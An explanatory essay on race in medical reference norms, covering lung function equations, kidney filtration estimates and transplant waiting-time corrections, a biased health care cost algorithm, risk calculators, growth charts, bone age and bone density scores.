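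The modern correction factor dates from 1974, when Charles Rossiter and Hans Weill studied Black and white asbestos workers in Louisiana. They argued that both groups lived and worked in similar conditions, which left innate differences as the explanation. This argument was weak, since men who work in the same plant may have had very different childhoods. Rossiter and Weill proposed a factor of 1.132, which has to divide the white prediction or, equivalently, multiply the Black patient's measurement. Dividing by 1.132 is the same as multiplying by about 0.88, the adjustment for Black populations that *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* reports for older equations. Adibi and Sadatsafavi describe 1.132 as a multiplier for the white norm, but that would raise the volume expected of Black patients.

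Some officials adopted the adjustment to protect Black workers. In 1978 the US workplace safety agency proposed a 15% correction in its rules on cotton dust, so that employers would not reject Black applicants with normal lungs, though it acknowledged other data that suggested 8%. But a survey published in 1990 found that 53% of 181 laboratories in the United States and Canada made no ethnic correction.

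Better data then made race-specific norms standard. In 1999 researchers derived equations from NHANES III, a large US government health survey, using 2,281 white, 2,508 African American and 2,639 Mexican American nonsmokers. In 2005 the ATS and its European counterpart began to recommend race-specific equations. In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), a network that pools data from laboratories around the world, published the GLI-2012 equations. They were based on 74,187 people, of whom 77.4% were white, 11.1% Southeast Asian, 6.7% Northeast Asian and 4.8% African American. GLI-2012 gives separate predictions for each of these groups and uses the average of the four for everyone else.

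The racial labels were rough. Investigators at some sites had assigned one category to all their participants, and Mexican Americans counted as white. All the data for Black people came from the United States, so it probably doesn't describe people in Africa.

GLI-Global, which the network developed in 2022, uses the same data but doesn't take the patient's race as an input. The network weighted each participant in inverse proportion to the size of their group, so that all four groups contributed equally. With the numbers above, one African American participant has about the same weight as 16 white participants. The ATS now recommends this norm, with the European society's endorsement.

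### One patient, three predictions

Bhakta and colleagues give the example of a six-foot-tall, 40-year-old man with an FEV1 of 3.50 liters. The first two rows below use their figures, with Z-scores calculated from the simple formula. The third row is an estimate based on Adibi and Sadatsafavi's calculation that, for Black adults, GLI-Global's predictions lie about 62% of the way from the African American prediction to the white one.

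| Equation | Predicted FEV1 | Lower limit | Percent of predicted | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLI-2012, white | 4.50 L | 3.56 L | 78% | −1.8 |
| GLI-2012, African American | 3.84 L | 2.95 L | 91% | −0.6 |
| GLI-Global (estimated) | 4.25 L | 3.3 L | 82% | −1.3 |

If the man is Black, his result is well within the normal range under GLI-2012 and still normal, but closer to the limit, under GLI-Global. If he is white, the same result is abnormal under GLI-2012 but normal under GLI-Global, so a doctor who would previously have ordered more tests may now send him home.

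A US standard for firefighters disqualifies applicants who have had asthma if their FEV1 is below 90% of the predicted value. If the Black applicant had that history, he would pass at 91% and fail at 82%, even though his lungs are the same in both cases.

### The assumption inside an average

GLI-Global's makers have described it as making no assumption about how much social conditions affect lungs. Adibi and Sadatsafavi show that it contains one anyway. Their measure is the distance that GLI-Global moves from a group's own prediction toward the white prediction, as a share of the gap between the two:

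implicit share = (GLI-Global − group's prediction) / (white prediction − group's prediction)

The gap for the man in the example is 0.66 liters. If harmful exposures caused all of it, the right norm would be 4.50 liters, because a Black man with the exposures of an average white man would exhale that much. If exposures caused none of it, the right norm would be 3.84 liters. GLI-Global's norm of 4.25 liters is right only if exposures caused 62% of the gap.

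To find this figure, Adibi and Sadatsafavi used data on 9,878 adults from later rounds of the NHANES survey, 2,089 of them Black. They moved the GLI-2012 predictions for Black and Asian adults toward those for white adults, trying every possible share of the gap, and looked for the share that made the Z-scores best match GLI-Global's. It was 62% for Black adults and 39% for Asian adults. The best estimates they cite are much lower, with social conditions contributing 26.3% of the gap between Black and white Americans and 6.6% of the gap between Asian and white Americans. With a share of 26.3%, the man's predicted value would be 4.01 liters, and his result would be 87% of that.

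The 26.3% comes from earlier work by Adibi, Sadatsafavi and others on the same survey, so it is not an independent check. Bhakta and colleagues cite a review in which social and economic factors explained between 2% and 43% of the gap in FEV1, well below 62%. However, such studies often rely on income and education, which are poor measures of what a person breathed as a child. In a South African study of bank employees, a broader measure of social status that included rank, home ownership and the fuel used at home explained as much of the variation in lung function as race did. The true share could therefore be higher than most estimates. Adibi and Sadatsafavi offer their 62% as a description of the equation and do not claim that the equation is wrong by any particular amount.

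The 62% figure is a by-product of giving four groups equal weight, and there were four groups because of the data the GLI had and how it sorted them. If it had merged its two Asian groups, Black participants would have made up a third of the weighted sample instead of a quarter, and the norm could have shifted for everyone. The GLI's researchers maintain that the weights have little effect. Similarly, if a developer gives labelers from four countries equal weight when training a reward model, the result depends on which countries are included.

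Equal weighting has also caused a more technical error. *Anomalous Differences Between the Global Lung Function Initiative 2023 and 2012 Spirometry* (Graham, Marcoux and colleagues, 2025) compares GLI-Global, which the paper calls GLI 2023, with the four sets of predictions it replaced. For women over age 78 and men over age 91 of average height, GLI-Global predicts a larger FVC than any of the four earlier sets did, even though an average should fall within the range of the values that went into it.

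The cause appears to be that the weights are the same at every age, while the mix of participants changes. White participants, who had the largest lungs, make up more of the weighted sample at older ages, so the fitted curve declines more slowly with age. Between 65 and 95, the predicted yearly loss of FVC, as a share of the predicted value, is smaller than under GLI-2012 by 35% for women and 26% for men. An old person whose lungs are aging normally can therefore seem to be getting worse. Some subgroups were also tiny. Among men aged 90 to 95, a single Northeast Asian participant caused a spike in his group's contribution because he counted 18.4 times as much as a white man.

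Graham and colleagues prefer the simple average of the four GLI-2012 predictions. This removes the anomaly, but giving the four groups equal weight also involves an assumption about exposures.

### Why predicting death is a poor test

Since nobody can check the predictions directly, researchers have asked whether the scores predict illness and death. GLI-2012 and GLI-Global predicted 11 outcomes about equally well, and supporters of removing race have cited results like this as evidence that nothing was lost.

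Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested how informative such evidence is. They selected NHANES participants who had smoked or had a respiratory diagnosis or symptoms, and added a third, plainly absurd equation that predicted the same FEV1 for every adult, regardless of age, sex, height or race. They then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen person who died had a worse score than a randomly chosen person who survived, which would be 0.5 by chance.

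| Death from any cause within | GLI-2012 | GLI-Global | Same prediction for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.604 | 0.640 | 0.787 |
| 20 years | 0.610 | 0.642 | 0.788 |
| 30 years | 0.568 | 0.592 | 0.747 |

The absurd equation, which makes a single prediction for all adults, easily wins at predicting death because it leaves age in the score. Suppose a healthy woman of 80 blows out 1.8 liters and a man of 30 with severe asthma blows out 2.2. Her result is worse than his when both are compared with that single prediction, and she is more likely to die within ten years, but he is the one with lung disease. A proper reference equation removes the effect of age so that a doctor can see the effect of disease, which also removes the best predictor of death.

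The test did not expose the absurd equation on symptoms either, as the three equations scored 0.643, 0.649 and 0.653 for breathlessness during exercise. The results also cast doubt on GLI-Global's small lead over GLI-2012 in predicting deaths. Black Americans die younger on average for many reasons besides their lungs, so a score that still varies with race may predict death slightly better without being a better measure of lung disease.

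### Good for prognosis, bad for job applicants

Evidence on mortality supports the race-averaged norm more strongly. In 2012 Burney and Hooper found that a given FVC in liters was associated with the same risk of death in Black and white people. Gaffney and colleagues later found that the higher death rate among Black participants in NHANES III disappeared once they accounted for FVC in liters. If these findings hold, a doctor should respond to an FVC of 3.5 liters the same way whatever the patient's race, and a norm that labels it healthy for one group hides a risk. Adibi and Sadatsafavi conclude that race-averaged scores suit medical care for this reason.

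Employers also use these scores to screen job applicants. A race-specific norm puts about 5% of healthy people in each group below the limit, so healthy applicants have the same chance of passing whatever their race. Under a race-averaged norm, with an estimated limit of 3.3 liters and assuming bell curves, about 17% of healthy Black men of the example's age and height would fall below the limit, compared with about 2% of healthy white men. When groups differ in their average volumes, a score generally cannot both carry the same risk in every group and flag the same share of each. Fairness researchers in computing had already proved this conflict in general form.

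The medical societies do not seem to have used that work. Adibi and Sadatsafavi reviewed seven society documents on removing race from clinical equations and found no citations of research from the main computing conference on fairness or any major machine learning conference. In turn, only 1.32% of the 39,203 citations in the fairness conference's papers from 2022 to 2024 were to medical journals. This count leaves out general journals such as *Science*, which published some of the best-known work on bias in health care, so the true share of citations to medical research is somewhat higher.

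Researchers project that a full switch from GLI-2012 to GLI-Global may change whether, or in what way, 12.5 million Americans count as having impaired breathing. The projection covers the 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79 who can complete the test. The table shows the net changes for Black and white people. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) is a lasting obstruction of the airways, often caused by smoking.

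| Outcome | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Low volumes without blocked airways | +2.34 million | −5.37 million |
| Moderate to severe COPD | +428,000 | −1.10 million |
| Disqualified from firefighting | +754,000 | −1.27 million |
| Moderate to severe impairment for work-related claims | +638,000 | −938,000 |
| Veterans' disability payments per year | +$1.10 billion | −$0.52 billion |

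The same shift that keeps a Black applicant from getting a job may increase a Black veteran's compensation. Across all groups, it would redistribute about $1.9 billion a year in veterans' compensation, affecting 413,000 people. The firefighting figures cover all adults exposed to dust or fumes at work. Most of them will never apply to a fire department, so far fewer careers are at stake. *Effects from using a race-neutral prediction equation for interpreting spirometry* (2025) found that, among 155 US service members sent for lung tests before deployment, GLI-Global raised the share with abnormal results from 9.8% to 11.6%, or about three more people.

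For lung transplants, the effect would have been widespread but mostly small. Of the 1,399 people on the US waiting list at the start of 2020, 89% would have changed position. Black and Asian candidates would have moved up 21 places on average, shortening their wait by about four days. One 72-year-old Black woman would have moved up 150 places and waited nearly five weeks less. The United States has since stopped using spirometry to rank candidates.

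### The case for each norm

Defenders of race-specific norms point to measured differences in lung function. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* reports that lung function in Black people is 12–15% lower than in white people of the same age, sex and height. A norm that doesn't adjust for this difference will label more healthy Black people as abnormal, which can mean needless tests and worry. Some patients may also miss out on an operation, because surgeons who used race-neutral results were less likely to recommend removing a lung cancer from Black patients. That could deny some of them a cure and spare others a dangerous procedure.

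The usual explanation for the gap was that Black people have longer legs and shorter trunks at the same height, which leaves less room for lungs. *A Race-neutral Approach to the Interpretation of Lung Function Measurements* (2023), which introduced GLI-Global, tested this on 6,984 people from NHANES III. Using sitting height made the equations slightly more precise but did not explain the differences between racial groups. This weakens the body-shape explanation but doesn't show that exposures cause the gap.

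Critics of race-specific norms reply that race is a crude stand-in for genes and living conditions, and that using a lower normal value for Black patients delays their diagnoses. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites research suggesting that race-specific equations lead doctors to underestimate COPD and overlook emphysema in Black patients. In a clinic, as with oximeters, a missed case is usually worse than a false alarm. The argument is weaker in hiring because, as Bhakta and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows whether lower average lung volumes put Black workers at greater risk on the job. Their workshop was not unanimous, and they warned about the recommendation's effects outside medicine.

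Specialists and the public seem to disagree. Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) surveyed US lung specialists for *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation* and found that 64% recommended race-averaged equations and 9% race-specific ones. Only 66 people answered, 29% of those invited, and nearly all worked in academic medicine. Adibi and Sadatsafavi surveyed 994 adults in 43 countries, with roughly equal numbers from ten racial and ethnic groups. For lung tests, 40.0% preferred the race-specific equations and 28.2% the race-averaged ones. About three quarters were comfortable with race as an input to medical calculators, rising to 87.9% if their doctor explained the reason. Fewer than half accepted a postal code, which some designers have proposed as a replacement for race. In a separate survey of 1,750 US adults, 79.8% wanted their doctor to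 use all available information, including race.

These answers do not show which norm is more accurate, and a third of the international respondents chose neither equation. Many also objected to the categories. Depending on the calculator, between 22% and 43% did not see themselves in any of its groups, and a race-specific norm is of little use to patients it cannot classify.

Some decisions can do without a population norm for volume. The ratio of FEV1 to FVC, which doctors use to detect blocked airways, hardly varies between racial groups. Doctors could also set thresholds at the point where treatment helps, as they do for blood pressure, but nobody has yet run the necessary trials for most lung diseases. If a worker is tested before starting a dusty job, later results can be compared with the first to detect a fall in volume, whatever the starting level. But the employer has no earlier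 result to use when deciding whether to hire the worker.

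## Correction factors and substitute targets: kidney function and health care need

A laboratory can measure how well a patient's kidneys filter, whereas nobody can measure how much air a sick patient would have blown out in good health. Doctors rarely order the kidney measurement, and for about two decades they relied instead on equations that raised the estimate for every Black patient by a fixed percentage. An algorithm for allocating extra health care did not use race, yet it gave Black patients the same ranking as white patients who were less ill.

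### From creatinine to a filtration rate

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, in milliliters, adjusted to a standard body size. To measure it, staff inject a substance that the kidneys remove, such as iohexol, and track how fast it disappears. This is slow, so doctors usually estimate the rate from creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Failing kidneys remove less creatinine, so its level in the blood rises. But muscular people produce more creatinine, so their level can be high even if their kidneys are healthy.

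The first widely used equation came from the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study in 1999. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, trace its history. It began with six inputs, and a version from 2000 kept four of them: creatinine, age, sex and race. *The Glomerular Filtration Rate* gives the later form, which with creatinine in milligrams per deciliter is:

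estimated GFR = 175 × creatinine^−1.154 × age^−0.203 × 0.742 (if female) × 1.212 (if Black)

For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.73, the equation gives a filtration rate of 17.0 if his record doesn't list him as Black, and 17.0 × 1.212 = 20.6 if it does. In the United States, patients can start to build up time on the kidney transplant list when they begin dialysis or when their estimated rate falls to 20 or below. Before dialysis, the same blood test would therefore let him start building up time only if his record doesn't list him as Black.

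With this multiplier, a Black patient reached the threshold only when the unadjusted value had fallen to 16.5. If that value drops by 2 a year, this happens 21 months after it passes 20. The average wait for a kidney is three to five years, so the delay matters. A second equation, from 2009, used a smaller multiplier, 1.159. It raises the same 17 to 19.7, so the man would have qualified.

### How a checkbox became a constant

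The Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) built the 2009 equation from people whose filtration had been measured directly. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate in observational and interventional studies* reports that 8,254 participants from 10 studies were used to fit the equation and 3,896 from 16 studies to check it. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, the researchers used stepwise regression, which keeps variables that improve a prediction, and it kept race along with creatinine, sex and age. The multiplier means that, at the same creatinine level, age and sex, measured filtration averaged about 16% higher in participants recorded as Black. The 1999 multiplier had weaker evidence behind it, resting partly on studies with few Black patients, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026).

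A regression can find such a difference but cannot explain it. The MDRD researchers attributed it to Black people having more muscle on average, which Obayemi and colleagues call a misconception without evidence. The equation did not include muscle as an input, so a frail 80-year-old Black woman got the same percentage increase as a Black bodybuilder. A patient with one Black and one white parent had to be put in one category or the other.

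The multiplier also changed with the equation, falling from 21% to 16%, and then to 8% in a 2012 equation that added cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle. The multiplier described how far estimates from creatinine were off, on average, for the Black participants in particular studies. If it had described Black people's kidneys, adding a second blood test should not have halved it.

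Laboratories nevertheless printed it as if it were a fact about the patient. Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive, in *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026), that reports typically gave two values, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. The second value was itself an unstated default for all other groups. *Evaluation of Race-Neutral Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in an Indian Population* cites preliminary data in which the 2009 equation, which had no separate adjustment for Indians, significantly overestimated their filtration.

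### The 2021 equation moved the errors

In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the use of race. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that the task force worked for ten months and recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt a new CKD-EPI equation without race. Researchers had refitted the equation to everybody together rather than just deleting the race multiplier, so the new curve is a compromise between the groups, much like an oximeter curve fitted to both light and dark skin. According to *CYSTATIN C*, the 2021 equation slightly overestimates kidney function in people who aren't Black and underestimates it in people who are.

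The 2009 equation was more accurate for patients who aren't Black. Europe's federation of clinical laboratories still supports it, but without the separate value for Black patients, citing their smaller share of Europe's population. Black patients in Europe therefore get an estimate fitted to patients who aren't Black.

Researchers disagree about how much removing race from the equation reduced its accuracy. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* contrasts two studies. Inker and colleagues found that the equation without race sorted patients into stages of kidney disease about as well as before, with a modest remaining bias. Hsu and colleagues found a larger bias and poorer accuracy without race, even after accounting for other influences on creatinine.

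If Hsu and colleagues are right, the multiplier brought the average estimate for Black patients closer to their measured filtration, and the man with a 17 may really have been nearer to 20. This complicates the usual account, repeated in The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the old equations made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, though that was true of many patients. The better case for removing the multiplier is that overestimates and underestimates have different consequences. An estimate that is too high delays a transplant, while one that is too low usually means seeing a specialist early. An underestimate can also do harm, since a doctor may reduce a drug dose or turn down a willing kidney donor because of it.

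Researchers usually report accuracy as P30, the share of estimates within 30% of the measured rate, which is too coarse to settle the matter. If a patient's measured rate is 20, any estimate from 14 to 26 counts as accurate. Estimates of 17 and 20.6 therefore both count, although only the estimate of 17 gets the patient onto the list.

The most promising solution is to measure cystatin C as well as creatinine. In the studies by Inker and Hsu, race made no difference to the accuracy of estimates based on cystatin C. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* reports that the 2021 equation combining the two markers was more accurate and had smaller differences between Black and other participants. The same review notes that the studies behind these equations typically excluded people with cancer, a gap unrelated to race.

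### Giving back the waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplants, banned race-based estimates of kidney function for its purposes on July 27, 2022. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) explains that every kidney transplant program then had a year from January 5, 2023, to search its list for Black candidates who would have qualified earlier without the race multiplier, and to apply for the lost waiting time on their behalf. Programs must still do this for new candidates. Only people registered as Black are eligible, so the correction depends on hospitals recording race accurately.

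OPTN (2024) counted 14,503 registrations with modified waiting times in the first year. The latest figures come from a March 2026 study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had received extra waiting time by June 2025. They gained a median of 1.7 years and a mean of about 2.4, for a total of 51,061 years, and 7,484 of them received a kidney during the study.

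After the policy began, the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings. It then declined slowly, but so did the rate for other candidates, so the decline doesn't show that the effect wore off. The rate for other candidates didn't drop significantly when the policy began. This is reassuring but a little surprising, because moving some people up a queue moves others down. The likely explanation is that the total number of transplants was growing, which would have hidden a small loss. The study compared rates before and after a single date, so another change at that time could also have contributed.

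The 21,119 are about 37% of the 56,344 Black candidates in the study's data. Khazanchi, perhaps counting a different group of candidates, told reporters that the share was below a third and that it surprised him. Some people learn that they have kidney disease only when their kidneys fail, so they have no earlier test to submit. Others probably had tests that nobody could find. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 Black patients whom the transplant network had identified as possible candidates for extra time. Only 109 received any. The hospital had no qualifying laboratory result for another 104, while 26 had left the list, 26 already had a transplant and 9 had died. The correction therefore depended on old records, and patients whose tests were scattered across several clinics were more likely to receive no extra time.

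### A score that predicted the wrong thing

Many US hospitals run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used product of this kind. They had its inputs, its target and the patients' later health records, whereas outsiders can normally see only a product's scores.

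Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, and left out race. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The software was designed to predict the cost of a patient's care in the coming year, and by that standard it worked. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, it cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An evaluator who checked the scores against cost would have found almost no bias, and the industry did check against cost. The Society of Actuaries used cost to measure accuracy when it evaluated ten leading products, including this one.

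Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the same scores with how sick patients were. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses can miss illness in people who see doctors less often, so the researchers also looked at test results. Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes, worse kidney function and more anemia than white patients with the same algorithm score.

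Both results can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their care also involved more spending on emergency visits and dialysis and less on surgery and specialists. Everybody in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the causes include transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. If a group receives less care for the same illness, an accurate prediction of its costs will understate how ill its members are.

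To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing the healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These are the study's best-known figures, but they don't show what a hospital would achieve by retraining the software on illness, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which the retrained software would have to predict.

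In a second experiment, the researchers tested retraining directly by training three models on the same data with the same method, again without race, and changing only the target. The table describes the top 3% of patients under each model.

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
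| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which might matter to a hospital that mainly wants to save money. But the middle row suggests that even such a hospital should reconsider using total cost, since these programs save money mostly by preventing emergencies. A developer who trains a reward model on labelers' votes makes a similar choice of target.

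Doctors' judgment corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Selecting the same number of patients by predicted illness would have raised the share to 29.2%.

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, and did not require changes to the rest of the software.

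### Two societies that kept race

Medical societies have removed race from several other calculators, including ones for heart disease and for the chance of a vaginal birth after a cesarean. But The Markup's *Is the Patient Black?* (2025) counted 42 risk calculators that still used race or ethnicity in March 2025. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that two societies refused to remove race, one from a calculator for thoracic surgery and the other from a calculator for fractures caused by osteoporosis. Both argued that removal would reduce accuracy too much and that the loss would be unfair to underserved groups.

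In a response to a congressional committee, the Society of Thoracic Surgeons defended its risk models by arguing that patients need an accurate estimate to decide whether to have an operation, and that hospitals shouldn't look worse for accepting high-risk patients. Suppose that 6% of Black patients and 4% of other patients die after some operation, that a fifth of patients are Black, and that nothing else in the calculator explains the difference. Without race, the calculator puts everyone's risk at 4.4%. A Black patient then agrees to surgery based on an estimate that is too low. A hospital that operates on 1,000 Black patients has 60 deaths where the calculator predicts 44, so it appears dangerous even if its care is average.

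A risk estimate that is right for advising a patient can be wrong for judging a hospital. The argument about patients is strong because surgeons can check the prediction by counting deaths in each group, which the makers of lung function norms could not do, and deaths count the same whatever care the patients could afford. The argument about hospitals is weaker. If some of the extra deaths result from worse care for Black patients, using a calculator that includes race to set the expected rate at 6% excuses the hospitals responsible.

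The International Osteoporosis Foundation defended race-specific versions of FRAX, a fracture risk calculator, after a task force of the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research reviewed them. If a group really does break bones less often, a calculator without race will overstate that group's risk, and some of its members will take drugs they don't need. Here, too, researchers can check predictions against actual fractures, as long as doctors diagnose fractures equally well in every group.

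### Wrong readings, wrong norms and wrong targets

A larger and more varied sample is the usual remedy for a biased instrument, but how much it helps depends on what is wrong with the instrument. A kidney estimate, like an oximeter's reading, can be plainly wrong. More volunteers make such errors easier to find, but removing the errors requires another signal, such as cystatin C. With lung function, adding people changes the norm without showing whether the norm is right.

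The health care score accurately predicted cost, which was the wrong quantity. The manufacturer had records for millions of patients, and more records would only have made those predictions more precise. Finding the fault required comparing the score with an outcome the software had not been trained to predict.

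## How long the errors lasted and how they were found

Obermeyer and colleagues described the fault in the health care score in 2019, after hospitals had used it for at least six years. That was quick by medical standards. Oximeter makers had been warned about thirty years before the Michigan analysis, and the bone age atlas is still in use after more than sixty years of criticism. Growth charts and bone density scores are also relevant comparisons, and growth charts show that a norm can describe one group accurately and still be the wrong target.

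### Growth charts

In 1977 the US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) published growth charts that clinics around the world came to use. The infant curves drew on a study in Ohio whose data went back to 1929. The babies were of European descent, and almost all of them drank formula (Grummer-Strawn, Reinold and Krebs, *Use of World Health Organization and CDC Growth Charts for Children*, 2010). Breastfed babies gain weight faster than formula-fed babies for the first few months, then more slowly. A healthy breastfed baby therefore seemed to grow well at first on the 1977 chart and then fall behind.

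Whitehead and Paul (2000), in *Long-term adequacy of exclusive breast-feeding*, recount how they noticed the problem in the early 1980s. They compared the weights of breastfed babies in The Gambia with the chart. The babies caught up a little after birth, then fell behind from about two months. Many of the mothers were undernourished, so a shortage of milk seemed a plausible reason. But the curve for babies from Cambridge, England, who were all very healthy, had essentially the same shape.

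A second norm had seemed to confirm the chart. International recommendations from 1973 implied that an average three-month-old needs 680 kilocalories a day. A mother's milk typically supplies just under 600, so milk alone again seemed to be enough for only about two months. Researchers later measured how much energy babies use, and the figure for three months fell to 540. The two norms had agreed because both were wrong in the same direction. A mother who trusted them might start other foods too early, which is dangerous where food is easily contaminated.

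The World Health Organization (WHO) had adopted the American data despite knowing their weaknesses. According to a 2004 paper for the WHO by Cutberto Garza and Mercedes de Onis, an expert group drew up criteria for an international chart in 1975. None of the available data met the criteria, but the group recommended the American data anyway. In 1990 the WHO set up a working group, which compared 226 breastfed infants from favorable homes with the chart. Their weights fell steadily relative to the chart from the second month to the twelfth. The group then checked 382 breastfed babies from Chile, Egypt, Hungary, Kenya and Thailand. These babies also fell behind the chart but kept pace with the 226.

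The working group concluded that WHO needed a standard, which describes how children should grow, instead of a reference, which describes how the children in some group do grow. A standard leaves out babies whose growth was slowed by their mothers' smoking. A reference based on a town where many mothers smoke counts those babies' weights as part of the normal range, so a clinic may overlook a baby whom smoke is harming.

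For the standard it released in 2006, WHO followed babies in Brazil, Ghana, India, Norway, Oman and the United States. Mothers had to breastfeed for at least a year, not smoke, and not be so poor that it limited the child's growth. Of the 1,743 enrolled, 882 met the feeding and smoking conditions and completed two years. Average length was nearly identical at the six sites, which is good evidence for using one length standard everywhere.

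Other evidence is more mixed. In an earlier study of breastfed babies whose mothers were well educated for their countries, Indian babies were about 15% lighter at 12 months than Australian ones. *Misclassification of stunting, underweight and wasting in children 0–5 years*, a study of children in the Netherlands, finds that the WHO standard misclassifies a considerable proportion of every ethnic group as stunted in the first six months. According to *Development of a New Growth Standard for Breastfed Chinese Infants*, 125 of the 180 countries that answered a WHO survey had adopted the standard, and 30 had not, mostly because they preferred local ones. The new WHO curves also rise faster at the start than the old ones, so some formula-fed babies may now seem to grow slowly in their first months.

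Grummer-Strawn and colleagues recommend the WHO standard for American children under two and a US reference from 2000 for older children. They also report that clinicians commonly use references as if they were standards. Doctors do the same with lung function norms. A lung function standard would require people who grew up with clean air, good food and no serious infections, and researchers would have to follow them for decades or rely on their memories. The votes that train a reward model are also a reference, because they record what some people preferred, but developers use them as a standard for what a model should write.

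### Bone age and bone density

Doctors estimate the maturity of a child's skeleton, called bone age, by comparing an X-ray of the hand with pictures in an atlas. They use bone age to investigate growth disorders and plan operations, and some authorities use it to decide whether an asylum seeker is a child. The most widely used atlas is by William Greulich and Idell Pyle. *Skeletal development of the hand and wrist* (Bunch, Altes and colleagues, 2017) traces it to 999 children in Ohio, whom researchers X-rayed repeatedly between 1931 and 1942. Most of the children whose X-rays were used for its pictures were white and well off.

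The atlas's average error for American children has since changed direction. Roche, Roberts and Hamill (1975), in *Skeletal Maturity of Children 6-11 years*, report on a national sample of 6,962 children from 1963–65. By a standard based mainly on the atlas, the children's bone ages were on average lower than their actual ages. Somasundaram, Ayyala and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement between three state-of-the-art deep learning bone age estimation models*, found that bone ages were on average higher than actual ages in 7,189 children whose hands a Cincinnati hospital had X-rayed after injuries between 2010 and 2020. Children now mature earlier, which probably explains part of the reversal, although the two studies also differed in the children's ages and in who or what read the X-rays.

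Somasundaram and colleagues used three AI models trained on radiologists' readings with the atlas. The table shows by how many months, on average, each model's estimates exceeded first the radiologists' readings on a public test set, and then the children's true ages in Cincinnati.

| Model | Test set labeled with the atlas | All Cincinnati children | White children | Black children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
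| Stanford | 0.04 | 7.03 | 6.22 | 9.33 |
| Cincinnati Children's | 0.92 | 3.20 | 2.42 | 5.33 |
| MedImageInsight | 3.7 | 4.60 | 3.97 | 6.20 |

The Stanford model was the furthest from the children's true ages, although it looks almost perfect on the test set. One child's bone age can correctly differ from their true age, but in a large group of healthy children the differences should roughly cancel out if the atlas fits them. The hospital did not check for growth disorders, and injured children may not be typical. A South Korean study found almost no average difference at two hospitals, so the error does not occur everywhere.

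*Is the Greulich and Pyle atlas applicable to all ethnicities?* (Alshamrani, Messina and Offiah, 2019) pooled 35 studies. Bone age was 0.37 years ahead of true age in girls of African descent. In Asian boys it was 0.8 to 1.35 years behind at ages 6 to 9 and half a year ahead at 17, when an overestimate can lead a court to treat a minor as an adult. The other groups showed no significant overall difference. With 50 analyses, two or three would be expected to look significant by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for similar errors at four neighboring ages.

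Their review also includes a small, weak study from Malawi, where children's bones lagged behind their age by a year and a half or more. The study suggested poor nutrition and diseases such as malaria as causes. This lag is an error for an official who wants to know a boy's age, but it may be exactly the information a doctor needs to judge whether he is healthy. So the atlas is a bad reference for Malawi but could still be a useful standard.

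Bone density scores are openly based on one group. A T-score is the number of standard deviations between a patient's bone density and the average for young adults. In 1994, a WHO group set a T-score of −2.5 as the threshold for osteoporosis in white women after menopause. For the hip, the average usually comes from white American women in their twenties, and the International Society for Clinical Densitometry recommends using it for women of every ethnic group and for men.

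Giving each group its own norm could make matters worse here. Suppose that bone density averages 0.86 grams per square centimeter in young white women and 0.95 in young Black women, with a standard deviation of 0.12 in both groups. A Black woman with a density of 0.56 scores −2.5 against the white norm and −3.25 against the Black one. Separate norms would therefore lead to more osteoporosis diagnoses among Black women, who break their hips less often than white women in the United States. How good the common norm is depends on how well it predicts fractures in each group, which researchers can check by counting fractures.

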